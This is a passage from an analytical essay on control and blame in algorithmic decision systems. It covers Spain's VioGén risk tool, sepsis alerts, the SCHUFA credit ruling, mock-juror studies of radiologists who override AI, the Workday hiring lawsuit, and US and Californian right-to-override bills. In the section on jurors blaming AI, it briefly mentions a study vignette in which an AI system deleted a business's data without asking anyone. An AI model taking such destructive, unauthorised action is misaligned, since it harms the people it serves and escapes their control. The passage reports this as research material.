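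### Managers, vendors and the keepers of records

When front-line staff lose control, their immediate superiors do not always gain it. VioGén's compulsory measures bind police commanders as well as officers, so the ministry has gained control over both. An officer who lacks the staff to give a woman the protection her risk level requires must report the problem to someone who can provide more staff, and record it in the system. A commander therefore cannot quietly decide to leave a high-risk woman without protection. At naviHealth, by contrast, the company's managers chose how closely patients' stays had to match the predictions.

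Vendors can have wider reach than any manager. A change to Epic's sepsis model could affect patients in hundreds of hospitals, although each hospital chooses its own cut-off and protocol. A vendor has most control when its customers cannot inspect or adjust the product and would find it hard to leave. Los Angeles dropped PredPol and UC Davis dropped the BioButton sensor, but a hospital would find it far harder to replace the system that holds every patient's records.

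In Spain the vendor seems to have less power. Police experts and academics designed VioGén's formula for the ministry. In December 2020 the government announced that it would use software from the company SAS to help reweight the risk indicators and find new ones. This could give the vendor's tools some influence over later versions. But according to the 2025 instruction, the system does not use machine learning and its cut-offs do not shift as it runs, so officials still have to decide on each change.

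Control over records determines who can find out whether a system works. The ministry keeps VioGén's formula secret and publishes little data. Its monthly totals show that 999 extreme-risk cases carried the alert for lethal violence at the end of January 2020, and 17 at the end of June. The pandemic lockdown may explain part of this 98% drop, but it looks more like a change in how the system or the police rated cases, though outsiders cannot confirm this from the totals.

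The treatment of women born abroad is a more serious example. Between 2015 and 2021, partners and former partners killed 43 Spanish-born and 41 foreign-born women who had made an earlier complaint. The per-capita rate was about five times as high for foreign-born women. Yet foreign-born women were only 1.86 times as likely to be in VioGén with a medium or high rating.

The ministry's explanation is that foreign-born women report fewer new assaults after their first complaint. Martínez Garay asks whether they suffer fewer assaults or are just less likely to go back to the police, perhaps because they fear deportation or depend on the man for money. If they go back less often, the records understate the danger they face, and so will a formula based on those records. The number of deaths is small, and the courts share responsibility for protecting these women, so the comparison does not prove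 that VioGén is at fault. But only the ministry has the data to settle the question. Catalonia publishes thousands of anonymised records from RisCanvi, the tool it uses to assess prisoners, which suggests that privacy need not stop the ministry from publishing its data.

Outside bodies can make organisations release some records. Sánchez (2026) reports in *Interior se ve obligado a revelar los fallos del sistema* that Spain's transparency council gave the Interior Ministry ten days to disclose the technical incidents recorded in both versions of VioGén.

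Keeping records of work can also change how people do it. *Accountability Capture* (Chappidi, Cobbe and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 100 people who build, manage or use algorithmic systems. Of these, 22% said employees had changed their behaviour after record-keeping began, and 23% said employees had tried to resist or evade it. One described colleagues who altered data in bulk to meet their targets and changed it back after the audit. Most of those who noticed changes in their organisation considered them positive, and some said staff had become more careful. The respondents came from an online panel and were mostly technical staff, so the percentages may not apply to nurses or police officers. Still, the resistance resembles what Brayne and Christin found in Los Angeles, and it means that managers with a complete log may have less control than they appear to.

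### Centralised rules before AI

Organisations centralised decisions long before they had AI. Benefit offices, armies and hospitals have used written rules for generations, and American federal courts have had sentencing guidelines since 1987. VioGén is a fixed questionnaire with a fixed formula, so machine learning would not explain any concentration of control there.

Central rules can also protect people from front-line officers. Martínez Garay recalls that 40 years ago many people in Spain thought it almost normal for a man to hit his wife. An officer who still thought so could do great harm with full discretion. The ban on lowering a risk level prevents such an officer from dismissing a danger that the formula has detected. The compulsory measures give a woman in a village the same claim to protection as a woman in Madrid. Under the 2025 protocol, police must also tell each woman her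 risk level and which indicators matter most in her case.

Martínez Cristóbal, a researcher at Rey Juan Carlos University in Madrid, takes the opposite view. He argues that VioGén and RisCanvi weaken officials' capacity to decide, and calls for a "reserve of humanity" that would return qualitative and empathetic judgement to public decisions. The two positions are partly compatible, because a rule can set a minimum and leave the expert free to do more. VioGén comes close to this, but understaffing makes it hard for officers to do more, and when the formula overestimates the risk to some women, protection officers have less time for others.

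The reply from history is weaker when the rule is secret. Spanish women cannot read the weights in VioGén's formula and argue against them, as anyone can with a sentencing guideline they think is too harsh. Software also makes it cheaper to apply a complicated rule to every case and check whether staff obeyed, so many more organisations can now afford central control. None of this makes central control wrong, but the people who exercise it should be identifiable and have to explain their choices.

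### When a score counts as a decision

European data protection law can now treat the producer of a score as the decision-maker. SCHUFA, Germany's best-known credit agency, calculates how likely people are to repay their debts and sells the scores to banks and other businesses. After a bank refused someone a loan, the applicant asked SCHUFA how it had calculated the score. SCHUFA described its method in general terms but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It argued that the bank had made the decision.

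The applicant relied on Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation. With some exceptions, this article gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. On 7 December 2023, in case C-634/21, the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that calculating a person's score is itself such a decision if a third party "draws strongly" on the score when deciding whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract with that person. The German court that referred the case had found that a poor score almost always led banks to refuse a loan.

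The judges wanted to close the gap that would exist if only the bank's refusal counted as a decision. The bank could then point to the employee who signed the refusal and deny that it was solely automated. The bank also could not explain the calculation, and SCHUFA, which could, would not have to explain it to the applicant under these rules. The ruling places the duties on the organisation that controls the calculation.

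The ruling does not turn every score into a decision. If a bank's staff regularly lend to people with poor scores because of other evidence, the bank may not be drawing strongly on the score. SCHUFA's legal position therefore depends partly on how freely its customers' employees can depart from its scores, and SCHUFA does not manage those employees. The court set no percentage at which reliance becomes strong. How often a different score would have changed the outcome is a better test of reliance than how often staff agree with the score.

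The ruling does not directly govern VioGén, because a separate directive covers data that police use to prevent crime. The Spanish law implementing that directive also restricts fully automated decisions, and requires any law permitting them to give people at least the right to human review. Martínez Garay argues that these rules apply to some of VioGén's steps, since the risk level automatically determines the police measures. A woman rated low-risk could then ask for a person to review her rating, but the review would mean little if the reviewer also had to accept the formula's result.

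## Where the blame goes

Suppose Adam Hart had given his patient the rapid infusion the protocol called for, and she had died with fluid in her lungs. Her family might have sued the hospital, his managers might have disciplined him, newspapers might have attacked the software, and Hart might have felt guilty for years. People call all of these blame, but different people decide each one, and they can fall on different parties.

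Legal liability is a duty, imposed by a court or agreed in a settlement, to pay compensation or accept a penalty. Workplace discipline is the employer's decision and ranges from retraining to dismissal. Public censure comes from journalists, politicians and ordinary people, who can blame a computer program as easily as a person. Felt responsibility is a person's sense that they partly caused a harm.

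In the dispute over nursing home stays, the plaintiffs are suing UnitedHealth, not the coordinators who ran the software. But the company fired one coordinator, Amber Lynch, for missing her targets. After a woman in Spain was killed by her former partner, the BBC's headline named the police algorithm rather than an officer.

Employment law widens the gap between liability and discipline, because an employer generally has to pay for harm that its employees carelessly cause at work. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes a Pennsylvania case in which the jury put 19% of the fault on an employee and 45% on the employer. The court added the two shares together, which took the employer to 64%, past the 60% mark at which Pennsylvania law can make one defendant pay the whole sum. A hospital may therefore pay all the damages for a nurse's mistake and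 still dismiss the nurse.

### Spread thin, lost or pushed down

Political theorists call it the problem of many hands when so many people contribute to a harm that nobody seems to deserve much blame for it. If Hart's patient had died, the vendor could have said that its software only warned of sepsis, and it would probably have been right. The managers could have cited the international guideline on fluids. The charge nurse was following the protocol, and Hart would have been obeying the charge nurse. Each excuse is reasonable, but together they would have left the family with nobody to hold responsible.

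The economist Dan Davies uses the term "accountability sink" for an arrangement, often a fixed rule, that prevents people harmed by a decision from reaching anyone who could change it. A nurse who tells a patient that the protocol requires a treatment can't change the protocol, and may not know who can. In *A Moral Agency Framework for Legitimate Integration of AI in Bureaucracies*, Schmitz and Bryson (2025) describe a similar "ethics sink" in public offices. They argue that these sinks result from choices about the software and the institution using it, and that AI does not make them inevitable.

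A second explanation is that blame disappears because nobody could have foreseen what the machine would do. If a program learns its own rules from data, its makers may be unable to predict its output, and it seems unfair to blame people for what they could neither predict nor control. The philosopher Andreas Matthias called this a responsibility gap.

On a third account, the blame falls on the front-line expert. Madeleine Elish calls a person in this position a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that takes the force of a crash to protect the people inside. A moral crumple zone instead protects the technology and the company behind it, at the expense of the nearest human operator. In medicine, Tom Lawton and colleagues have warned that clinicians could become "liability sinks", legally responsible for the errors of software they did not choose.

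The crumple-zone account contradicts the many-hands account. A hospital's procedures can't spread the blame for a death so widely that nobody carries it and also leave the nurse with most of it. Both accounts can be true only of different cases or different kinds of blame. Critics who say that organisations concentrate control while spreading blame therefore have to say which kind of blame they mean. If Elish is right, blame falls mostly on the people with the least control.

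The cases described so far show little sign of a responsibility gap. In the Boston study, only about one in seven of the hospital stays flagged by Epic's sepsis model involved sepsis. A hospital that uses the suggested cut-off can therefore know that most alerts will be false, even though it cannot know which ones. Managers who can foresee the error rate can plan for it, and it is fair to hold them responsible if they don't.

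Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026), in *Unsafe at any AUC*, find the same in older technological disasters such as the loss of the space shuttle Challenger. In many of these disasters, which people often regard as freak accidents, someone knew of the danger beforehand and the organisation failed to act. Kroll and colleagues also discuss a program that chose patients for extra care by predicting how much each would cost. Less is spent on Black patients in the United States for the same illness, so the program underestimated their needs. Its developers had worried about bias but did not see that predicting cost would cause it, an oversight for which someone can be held responsible.

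Kroll and colleagues partly support both of the other accounts. They hold that accidents usually have several contributing causes and often no single culprit, as the many-hands account says. But they criticise common approaches to AI safety for "laundering responsibility for safety to front-line developers or to end-consumers", which is closer to Elish's account.

### How jurors judge a radiologist who overrides AI

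Some of the best evidence on who gets blamed comes from experiments in which ordinary people act as jurors. In a study by Michael Bernstein and colleagues, described in Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025), more than 1,300 people read about two lawsuits against radiologists, one who had missed bleeding in a stroke patient's brain and another who had missed an abnormality in the chest of a patient who later died.

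The researchers assigned each participant at random to one of five versions. In one version, the radiologist worked without AI. In the others, AI had either found the abnormality that the radiologist missed or missed it too, and some participants also learned how often the AI was wrong.

A 2026 follow-up used the brain case again, with 282 new participants. The details here come from an early version of the paper, *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*. In the case, AI correctly flagged the scan, but the radiologist saw no bleeding. The patient received a drug that makes bleeding worse and suffered permanent brain damage. Half the participants read that the radiologist had looked at the scan once, after seeing the AI's result. The rest read that the radiologist had looked at it twice, before and after seeing the result.

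| Study | What the jurors read about the missed brain bleed | Sided with the patient |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | The radiologist had no AI | 56% |
| 2025 | AI missed the bleed too | 50% |
| 2025 | AI missed it too, and jurors learned how often its all-clears were wrong | about 33% |
| 2025 | AI found the bleed | nearly 75% |
| 2026 | AI found the bleed, and the radiologist read the scan once | 75% |
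| 2026 | AI found the bleed, and the radiologist read the scan twice | 53% |

The radiologist makes the same mistake in every row. Compared with having no AI, the radiologist's position improved by only about six points when the AI had made the mistake too, and worsened by nearly 20 points when the AI had been right.

Some penalty is reasonable, because a radiologist who misses a bleed after a warning has ignored evidence that a radiologist without AI never had. How much the warning should count depends on how often the AI raises false alarms. If most of its flags are false, radiologists have to dismiss flags routinely, and one wrong dismissal is weak evidence of carelessness. Jurors who don't know the error rate cannot make this allowance. Bernstein suspects that many people think of AI as "magic" that gets everything right.

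Hindsight probably adds to the penalty. *Error and discrepancy in radiology*, a review from before the current wave of AI, quotes the radiologist Leonard Berlin as saying that even lay people can see an abnormality on a scan once someone has pointed it out, and that jurors find it hard to excuse a trained specialist who missed it. A correct AI flag points out the abnormality in advance.

Telling jurors the AI's error rate helped the radiologist. When the AI had also missed the bleed, the share of jurors siding with the patient fell from half to a third once they learned its false omission rate, the proportion of its all-clear results that are wrong. The figure presumably made the bleed look like one a careful reader could miss. According to Bernstein, knowing that AI makes errors also gives people more sympathy for radiologists who contradict it. But a radiologist can use an error rate in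 court only if someone has measured it and is willing to disclose it, and the vendor and the hospital are better placed to do both than the radiologist.

Reading the scan twice lowered the share to 53%, about the same as for a radiologist without AI in the earlier study. Jurors may have thought two readings more careful than one, or given the radiologist credit for forming an independent opinion. But the extra reading takes time, and here it didn't help the patient, because the radiologist missed the bleed both times. AJMC (2026), a managed-care journal, notes that the study cannot predict real verdicts and that nobody knows whether two readings would help when the AI also misses the abnormality.

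### The doctor's double exposure

Aiersilan (2026), in *Algorithmic Authority & the Clinical Standard of Care*, writes that a court might hold doctors liable either for relying on a wrong recommendation or for failing to use an accurate tool that was available. The radiology study offers some support for this. Half of its mock jurors sided against a radiologist who had agreed with a wrong all-clear, and nearly three-quarters sided against one who had dismissed a correct warning.

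An earlier experiment, reported in *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (2020), supports this. Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer asked 2,000 American adults to judge a physician whose treatment had harmed a patient. An AI system had recommended either standard or unusual care, and the physician had either accepted or rejected its advice. When the AI recommended standard care, participants judged physicians who accepted the advice less liable than those who rejected it. When the AI recommended unusual care, rejecting the advice and giving standard care did not similarly protect physicians.

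These attitudes could raise the override threshold even in a hospital that never punishes anyone for overriding. A radiologist may face a jury for wrongly dismissing a flag, but is seldom sued for the unnecessary scan that results from wrongly accepting one. In Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception*, Grayson Baird, who worked on both radiology studies, says that patients then face anxiety and needless tests, and that everyone who pays for health care shares the cost.

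But when the AI gives an all-clear, the legal incentive is to disagree with it, because a radiologist who wrongly agrees has missed a bleed, which is a greater legal risk than ordering an unnecessary test. Fear of lawsuits therefore pushes doctors to order more tests, and to follow the software only when it has found something. A manager's target for agreement with the software would push them to follow it whether or not it has found something.

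Court judgments so far show little about how serious the double exposure is. No published judgment appears to have held a doctor liable for overriding correct advice from AI, or to have settled when following wrong advice is negligent. This is weak evidence that doctors are safe, because most malpractice claims end in settlements that never reach the public record, and the others can take years. Lawsuits over new technology also arrive late. Berlin's figures for Cook County, Illinois, show that the first lawsuit over ultrasound came more than ten years after the technology was introduced. The delay was eight years for CT scans and four for MRI.

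Doctors expect to carry much of the liability. *Radiologist burnout* cites a survey by the European Society of Radiology in which 41% of respondents thought the radiologist would be legally responsible for harm from an AI system, and another 41% preferred to share responsibility with the manufacturer. Some hospitals keep the AI's findings permanently with the patient's images, so a lawyer can easily find a warning that a radiologist dismissed years before. *The impact of the introduction of artificial intelligence in radiology*, a 2020 article on Britain and Ireland, observed that courts had so far seemed reluctant to hold the developers of health care AI liable. This evidence is consistent with Lawton's warning about liability sinks, but expectations and a few early cases are far from enough to prove it.

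Aiersilan proposes treating the doctor and the AI as a single unit that is jointly responsible. Since software cannot pay damages or lose a licence, the doctor would presumably bear the consequences. In the same essay, Aiersilan suggests that hospitals formally protect clinicians who override a "flawed" recommendation. This would cover doctors who turn out to be right, who seldom need protection. It would not cover those most at risk, who had good reason to override the software but turned out to be wrong.

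### When jurors blame the AI itself

Some people blame the software, although it can't legally be at fault. Nguyen and colleagues gave each of 199 Americans two of four stories about harm involving generative AI. In one, an AI system deleted a business's data without asking anyone. Participants assigned percentages of fault to the victim, the company that had deployed the AI, the person using it and the AI. The researchers then told them that the AI was not a legal person and could not be at fault, and asked them to divide the blame again.

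In the first round, 36% of the participants gave the AI some of the blame in at least one story. If the company that deployed the AI were responsible for it, as an employer is for an employee, the AI's share should then have moved to the company. But in 71 of the 97 cases where someone had blamed the AI, at least part of that share went to the user or the victim.

Much of this shift was proportional. When people scale up the remaining shares to total 100%, everyone's share grows a little. But in 26 of the 95 cases where the researchers could calculate proportional shares, the user or the victim received clearly more than a proportional share. Three participants who read about a leaked manuscript all first assigned 10% of the blame to the victim, 40% to the company, 35% to the user and 15% to the AI, but their second answers were quite different.

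| Participant | Victim | Company | User |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moved the AI's share to the company | 10% | 55% | 35% |
| Scaled everyone up | 12% | 47% | 41% |
| Moved blame to the victim and user | 25% | 30% | 45% |

If the loss were $100,000 and everyone paid only for their own share of the fault, the company would owe $55,000 under the first answer and $30,000 under the last. The victim's total compensation would fall from $90,000 to $75,000. In places that still apply contributory negligence, a rule that denies compensation to anyone even slightly at fault, the victim would get nothing under either answer. Participants who learned of rules with such sharp cut-offs rarely changed their answers enough to cross a cut-off.

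These results partly fit the crumple-zone account, because participants who first blamed the AI often shifted that blame to the person using it. Some also shifted blame to the victim, whom Elish's term leaves out. Nearly two-thirds of participants never blamed the AI, so they had no blame to reassign. The users in the stories were also not professionals whose employers had told them to follow the software, and jurors might be more lenient toward a nurse who was following orders.

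### What people feel when the software leaves them no choice

Felt responsibility follows a different pattern. In *Don't blame me* (Faas, Uth and colleagues, 2026), 274 people without special training supervised a simulated delivery drone. In each of ten short videos, the drone got into trouble, for instance from bad weather or a broken camera, and the participant had seven seconds to choose among six actions. A simulated AI greyed out actions it classed as unsafe, leaving six, four, two or one to choose from, depending on the group. Participants could also reject every action. In the last video the drone crashed whatever they did, so everyone experienced a failure before answering questions about responsibility.

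People with one available action felt less responsible than those with two, four or six. They also felt they had contributed less to the crash and understood less about it. Having two, four or six actions made no measurable difference. People with one action decided faster, and they made better decisions because the AI had left them the right action in every video but the last.

These participants felt less responsible, but every group rated the developer's responsibility about the same. The results for the AI are less clear, because the paper's summary reports no change but one of its statistical tests showed a difference between the group with one action and the group with six. For felt responsibility, the experiment supports the idea that blame can disappear. Jolly and colleagues found that people behave less ethically when an algorithm restricts them, which suggests why an employer should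 worry about this.

Every group could reject all the actions it was offered, including the group offered only one. That group did so in only about 3% of its decisions, and the other groups did so even less often. Faas and colleagues call this a pseudo-choice, because refusing could not save the drone. A nurse who can override an alert only by risking her job has a better choice, since her refusal may save the patient. But an organisation that counts her right to refuse as proof of human control is relying on a choice it has made very risky for her.

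An experiment with no real victims cannot show how a nurse would feel after a patient's death. Melissa Beebe, who followed an alert she believed was wrong, described "moral distress". Professional training may keep people feeling responsible in situations where participants in an online study would not. If so, a nurse who has to follow a strict protocol could feel guilt that the protocol's designers do not.

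### Suing the vendor

Workday sells software that employers use to manage job applications, and *Mobley v. Workday* tests whether the company can be legally liable for how its tools screen applicants. Derek Mobley sued Workday in federal court in California in 2023. He and other applicants allege that its AI tools screened people out because of race, sex, age or disability.

American laws against discrimination in hiring bind employers, their agents and employment agencies. Workday does not employ the people it screens. Akin Gump's *Court Allows Discrimination Claims Against AI Hiring Tool to Proceed* (2026), a law firm's summary, explains that the court refused to treat Workday as an employment agency because nothing showed that it recruited candidates. But the court accepted that Workday could be an agent, because its customers had plausibly handed it their traditional task of rejecting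 some applicants and advancing others. The court looked at who in effect makes the decision, as the European court did in its ruling on SCHUFA's credit scores. Applicants could still sue the employers too.

Workday argues that its customers' staff make the hiring decisions. According to Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026), the company says its tools look only at qualifications and do not make hiring decisions "in California or anywhere else". If a court accepts this, responsibility passes to recruiters and their employers, even where recruiters see little beyond the software's ranking.

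Judge Rita Lin mostly refused to narrow the case in June 2026. She held that California's discrimination law can apply to applicants outside the state, because Workday allegedly acted from its headquarters there. She also allowed a claim that the software uses signs of illness, such as gaps in employment, to reject disabled people. But she dismissed a claim on behalf of Asian American applicants on procedural grounds. Law360's timeline of the case, *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*, records that the same month the court let Workday withhold its own tests for bias, because lawyer-client privilege protects them. The plaintiffs will have to show discrimination without what may be the most direct evidence of it. In July, Workday lost its request for an early appeal on whether job applicants can sue over practices that merely have a worse effect on older people.

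The next dispute is over whether applicants can sue as a group. More than 15,000 people have joined the age claim, which the court provisionally allowed to proceed collectively in May 2025. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) reports that on 10 November 2026 Workday asked the court to break up this group and to refuse the larger classes the plaintiffs want, which could include millions of people. The company says it only supplies software and made none of the disputed hiring decisions. It argues that each employer turns on and configures the tools, so a court would have to decide job by job whether Workday acted as an agent. It also says there is no evidence that its AI scored most of the people who have joined.

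This is the problem of many hands used as a legal argument. More than 11,500 organisations use Workday's software, and if responsibility has to be worked out separately for every job, few applicants will find a lawsuit worth the cost. The argument may still be correct. Workday points out that applicants report the same results, rejection or silence, from 112 employers that used a disputed feature and nearly 500 that did not. Most applicants everywhere are rejected or hear nothing, so the comparison cannot rule out discrimination, but it does show that a rejection reveals little about the software.

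The hearing on both requests is set for 9 March 2027. No court has yet decided whether Workday's software discriminated against anyone.

### The last person who could have stopped it

Those who would hold the front-line expert responsible have a good reply. The vendor and the managers act months before anyone falls ill, and only the nurse at the bedside can see the catheter and stop the infusion. If she isn't held responsible for that last check, she may stop making it. A patient also has a better claim against a person who could have helped and didn't than against a committee that approved a protocol two years ago.

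The software itself may make the last person worse at checking, though the reply assumes they can still check properly. *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists*, a small study of lung cancer on chest X-rays, found that radiologists missed 2.7% of the abnormalities when they worked without AI. When AI wrongly told them that nothing was there, they missed between 20.7% and 33.0%. At those rates, roughly nine in ten of the misses would not have happened without the AI's wrong answer. A fair account of the blame would therefore include whoever gave the radiologists the software.

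The reply is hardest to defend when someone sees the danger but can't override the software without risking discipline. Suppose a nurse is fairly sure that a rapid infusion recommended by the software will harm her patient. Her hospital punishes staff who override the software wrongly but seldom looks at cases where they were wrong to follow it. She starts the infusion and the patient dies.

Faas and colleagues cite two conditions that philosophers usually set for moral responsibility: the person must have helped cause the harm and understood the situation well enough. This nurse meets both. She could also have refused, as Hart did in a similar position, and fear for one's job does not excuse letting someone die. If she said nothing to a physician, she deserves some of the blame. She deserves much less if the harm was uncertain, or if she raised the alarm and a superior told her to go ahead.

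But the managers who wrote the penalty meet the same two conditions. They could foresee that a penalty that discourages objections would silence some justified ones. They could have removed it for every future patient, calmly and in advance, whereas the nurse had only minutes to help one patient. She is the easiest person to identify because she came last, but the managers could also have prevented the death.

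Blaming the nurse for following a wrong recommendation has one practical advantage in that it gives her more reason to speak up. Suppose the penalty is 9 for wrongly overriding the software and 1 for wrongly following it, so that she overrides only when she is at least 90% sure it is wrong. Raising the penalty for wrongly following it to 9 lowers her threshold to 50%, but so does lowering the penalty for wrongly overriding it to 1. When she is 50% sure, her expected penalty is 4.5 under the first policy and 0.5 under the second, whatever she decides. A hospital that wants nurses to catch the software's errors can therefore get the same decisions with the smaller penalties, and nurses who expect less punishment are probably also more willing to report what went wrong.

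An older understanding of office work supports sharing the blame in this way. Schmitz and Bryson describe a bargain, taken from the political scientists Hood and Lodge, in which officials accept limits on their discretion and in return carry little blame for decisions that follow the rules. A soldier or a benefits clerk may dislike some rules but knows who answers for them. The nurse in this example has lost her discretion without being protected from blame. Her hospital could restore the bargain by taking responsibility for the protocol when she follows it, or by letting her depart from it and holding her responsible for her own judgement. If it does neither, it has no good grounds for making her the one who answers for the death.

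## Laws that protect the right to override

A hospital can give its nurses the right to override an alert and still discipline them for using it. Lawmakers in the United States and Europe have tried to prevent this with four kinds of rule, and a single bill may combine several of them.

A duty to preserve professional judgement requires the employer to leave trained staff free to decide. A ban on retaliation forbids the employer to punish them for overriding the software. A limit on shifting liability applies after someone has been harmed, and stops a hospital or vendor from escaping a lawsuit by blaming the person who followed the software. A requirement for human decision-making forbids the organisation to let software decide alone.

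These rules affect the override threshold, F/(F + G), in different ways, where F is the expert's expected penalty for a wrong override and G is the expected penalty for wrong compliance. A ban on retaliation lowers F. A duty to preserve judgement lowers F only if the employer relaxes its own rules in response. A limit on shifting liability mainly raises what the hospital or vendor can expect to pay for bad advice, which gives it a reason to welcome justified overrides. A rule requiring a human decision changes neither penalty, because the person who decides may be the same nurse, answering to the same supervisor.

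### The Right to Override Act

The most detailed American proposal is the *Right to Override Act*, which Senators Edward Markey and Richard Blumenthal introduced in the U.S. Senate on 9 October 2025. It covers programs built on clinical guidelines as well as those that learn from data, so it would apply to a dispute like Adam Hart's whichever type had raised the alert. It also covers staff who decide whether a health plan will pay for care, probably including naviHealth's coordinators.

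Under the bill, an employer that uses such software must adopt a policy that lets health professionals override it promptly when they judge that an override is appropriate for the patient. They must be acting within their scope of practice, meaning the tasks their licence allows. Because the bill relies on their judgement at the time, it protects a nurse who had good reasons for an override but turned out to be wrong. Aiersilan's proposal to protect overrides of "flawed" recommendations would not cover that nurse.

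The employer must also train staff in when and how to override, and set up a committee on the software with at least as many non-managers as managers. Any union at the workplace gets a seat. The committee meets at least every three months and reports its findings. The employer must review its suggestions but may reject them, and managers could still choose the cut-off and write the protocol.

The forbidden punishments include dismissal and demotion, but also a worse schedule, a poor performance review, a lost training opportunity and the withdrawal of a doctor's right to admit patients. A hospital would so find it hard to replace open discipline with less obvious penalties.

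For complaints to the Department of Labor, the bill borrows its standard of proof from a law that protects airline workers who report safety problems. An employee has to show only that the override contributed to the punishment. The employer must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have acted the same way without the override. Amber Lynch, the naviHealth coordinator, lost her job after missing both her length-of-stay target and her paperwork deadlines. Under this standard, the company would have had to show that it would have fired her for the missed deadlines alone.

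The department could fine an employer up to $76,987 per violation, and up to $769,870 for repeat violations. Employees could also sue. A nurse who lost $90,000 in pay could receive up to three times that amount, plus between $5,000 and $20,000 for each act of punishment. A judge could order the hospital to take her back while the case continued. The hospital could not use an arbitration clause she had signed earlier to keep her out of court.

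### The limits on override data

The bill also requires employers to prohibit sharing data on how often an identifiable professional follows or departs from the software. It makes exceptions for telling patients about decisions on their care and for legal proceedings, including malpractice cases. Employers may still review how well the software performs.

This would make it harder for managers to rank nurses by their overrides. But a hospital needs individual records to find out whose overrides are good. With only combined figures, a court could not have identified the few bail judges who did better than the algorithm in the study by Angelova and colleagues.

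The bill forbids sharing the data but not collecting it, and doesn't make clear whether a hospital's own quality team could see a nurse's record. If the team could not, the hospital would struggle to help a nurse who regularly dismissed real cases of sepsis. A narrower rule could let a clinical reviewer see each override alongside the patient's outcome, and withhold the raw count of overrides from the managers who decide pay and discipline.

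### What the bill leaves alone

The U.S. Senate bill does not protect health professionals from malpractice or negligence claims over care they provide when they override software. Removing the employer's penalty would therefore leave the legal part of F in place, and mock jurors have been harsh on radiologists who dismissed a correct AI warning. Keeping malpractice claims is still reasonable, because a patient harmed by a careless override should still be compensated.

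The bill doesn't protect staff who follow bad advice either, so G stays roughly the same. Lowering F without lowering G is the most direct way to reduce a threshold that an employer has made too high.

LegiScan's tracking page for the *Right to Override Act* (2025) lists three Democratic sponsors and one action, the bill's referral to the Senate health committee on the day they introduced it. The bill will lapse unless Congress passes it before the session ends in early January 2027.

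### Protection for overriding and for relying

California came closer to enacting such a ban. Assemblymember Liz Ortega wrote AB 2575 with the backing of the California Nurses Association and the state's labour federation. *AB 2575* (2026), the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis for a hearing on 21 April, describes the bill as introduced to the committee and the amendments Ortega accepted.

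Unlike the federal bill, AB 2575 protected health workers from punishment by their employer both for overriding software and for following software the employer had supplied or approved. Ortega argued that employers press staff to defer to software that may be wrong, and that staff then risk being blamed when its advice fails. Protecting both choices would partly restore the bargain in which people who give up discretion also carry less blame.

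The amendments narrowed the ban to punishment "based solely on" the worker's override or reliance. An employer with any second reason could argue that the law did not apply, and Lynch's missed paperwork would probably have counted as one. The amendments also removed protection for a worker's request to override, which matters to nurses like Melissa Beebe who say they need a physician's approval before departing from a protocol. They kept the worker's duty to meet the standard of care, so a hospital could still discipline a nurse for a careless override.

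Here is an example, with invented numbers, of how much the word "solely" could matter. Suppose a nurse expects a penalty of 18 for a wrong override, with 16 from her employer and 2 from courts or her licensing board. She expects a penalty of 2 for wrong compliance, with 1 from each source.

| Rule | Wrong override (F) | Wrong compliance (G) | Override threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 18 | 2 | 0.90 |
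| Employer may not punish overriding | 2 | 2 | 0.50 |
| Employer may not punish overriding or relying | 2 | 1 | 0.67 |
| Same ban, but the employer finds another reason in three cases out of four | 14 | 1.75 | 0.89 |

The nurse is somewhat readier to comply when the law protects both relying on the AI and overriding it than when it protects only overriding, but far less ready than with no protection. The loophole weakens the protection much more, because the threshold hardly moves from 0.90 if employers can usually name a second reason.

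AB 2575 would also have required hospitals and clinics to tell staff, at least 90 days before first using a program on patients, what data it used, how it produced its output, how it had been validated and what its known limits were. Beebe complained that she could not know why the algorithm had flagged her patient, and a general description of the program would have only partly addressed that complaint.

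A simpler provision might have had more effect. The amended bill required the information to include a notice that workers may override the software when they judge it appropriate for the patient, according to the California State Assembly's analysis, *AB 2575* (2026). Many nurses in the union survey believed they had no such right. A nurse who trusts the notice will expect a smaller penalty for overriding, even if her hospital's policy was already lenient.

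### When a hospital blames the person who complied

A superseding cause is a later event that frees someone who acted earlier from liability. Suppose a program recommends a dangerous dose, a doctor accepts it, and the patient is harmed. The program's vendor might argue that the doctor's failure to override the program, rather than its recommendation, legally caused the harm. If the court agreed, the vendor would owe nothing.

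AB 2575 would have barred anyone who developed, modified, selected or deployed the software from making that argument. As the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection explains, defendants could still have disputed whether the software caused the harm, or argued that someone else was partly at fault. In the example, the vendor could have tried to show that the doctor was 70% responsible. If it succeeded and each paid only their own share, the vendor would have owed $300,000 and the doctor $700,000.

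The bar would have lowered the doctor's penalty for following wrong advice and raised the vendor's. By itself, this would give the doctor slightly less reason to check the advice. But it would give the vendor more reason to improve the program, and the vendor can prevent the same mistake in every hospital that uses it.

The practical effect might have been modest. Courts generally accept a later mistake as a superseding cause only if it was hard to foresee, and experiments have repeatedly shown that doctors accept wrong advice. A hospital must also usually pay for its employees' negligence, so blaming its nurse would seldom free it from liability. The bar would have mattered most to vendors and to hospitals whose doctors are independent contractors.

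Section 1714.46 of California's Civil Code already bars a defendant that developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in its defence that the AI caused the harm autonomously. A company can still try to put all the blame on the person who trusted the AI. AB 2575 would have barred that argument too.

### Nurses against hospitals and physicians

The nurses' argument was mainly about fear of retaliation. In an April 2026 press release, National Nurses United quoted Ortega's aim that no health worker should have to choose between protecting patients and "facing retaliation for questioning A.I." The California Nurses Association told the committee that software increasingly influences treatment, discharge and nurses' workloads, while state law does little to protect professional judgement or establish who is responsible for harm.

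Hospitals, health plans and business groups opposed the bill, and so did the California Medical Association, which represents physicians. The bill would have protected physicians from retaliation, but many physicians also run practices, which would have had to make the disclosures and would have lost the superseding-cause defence.

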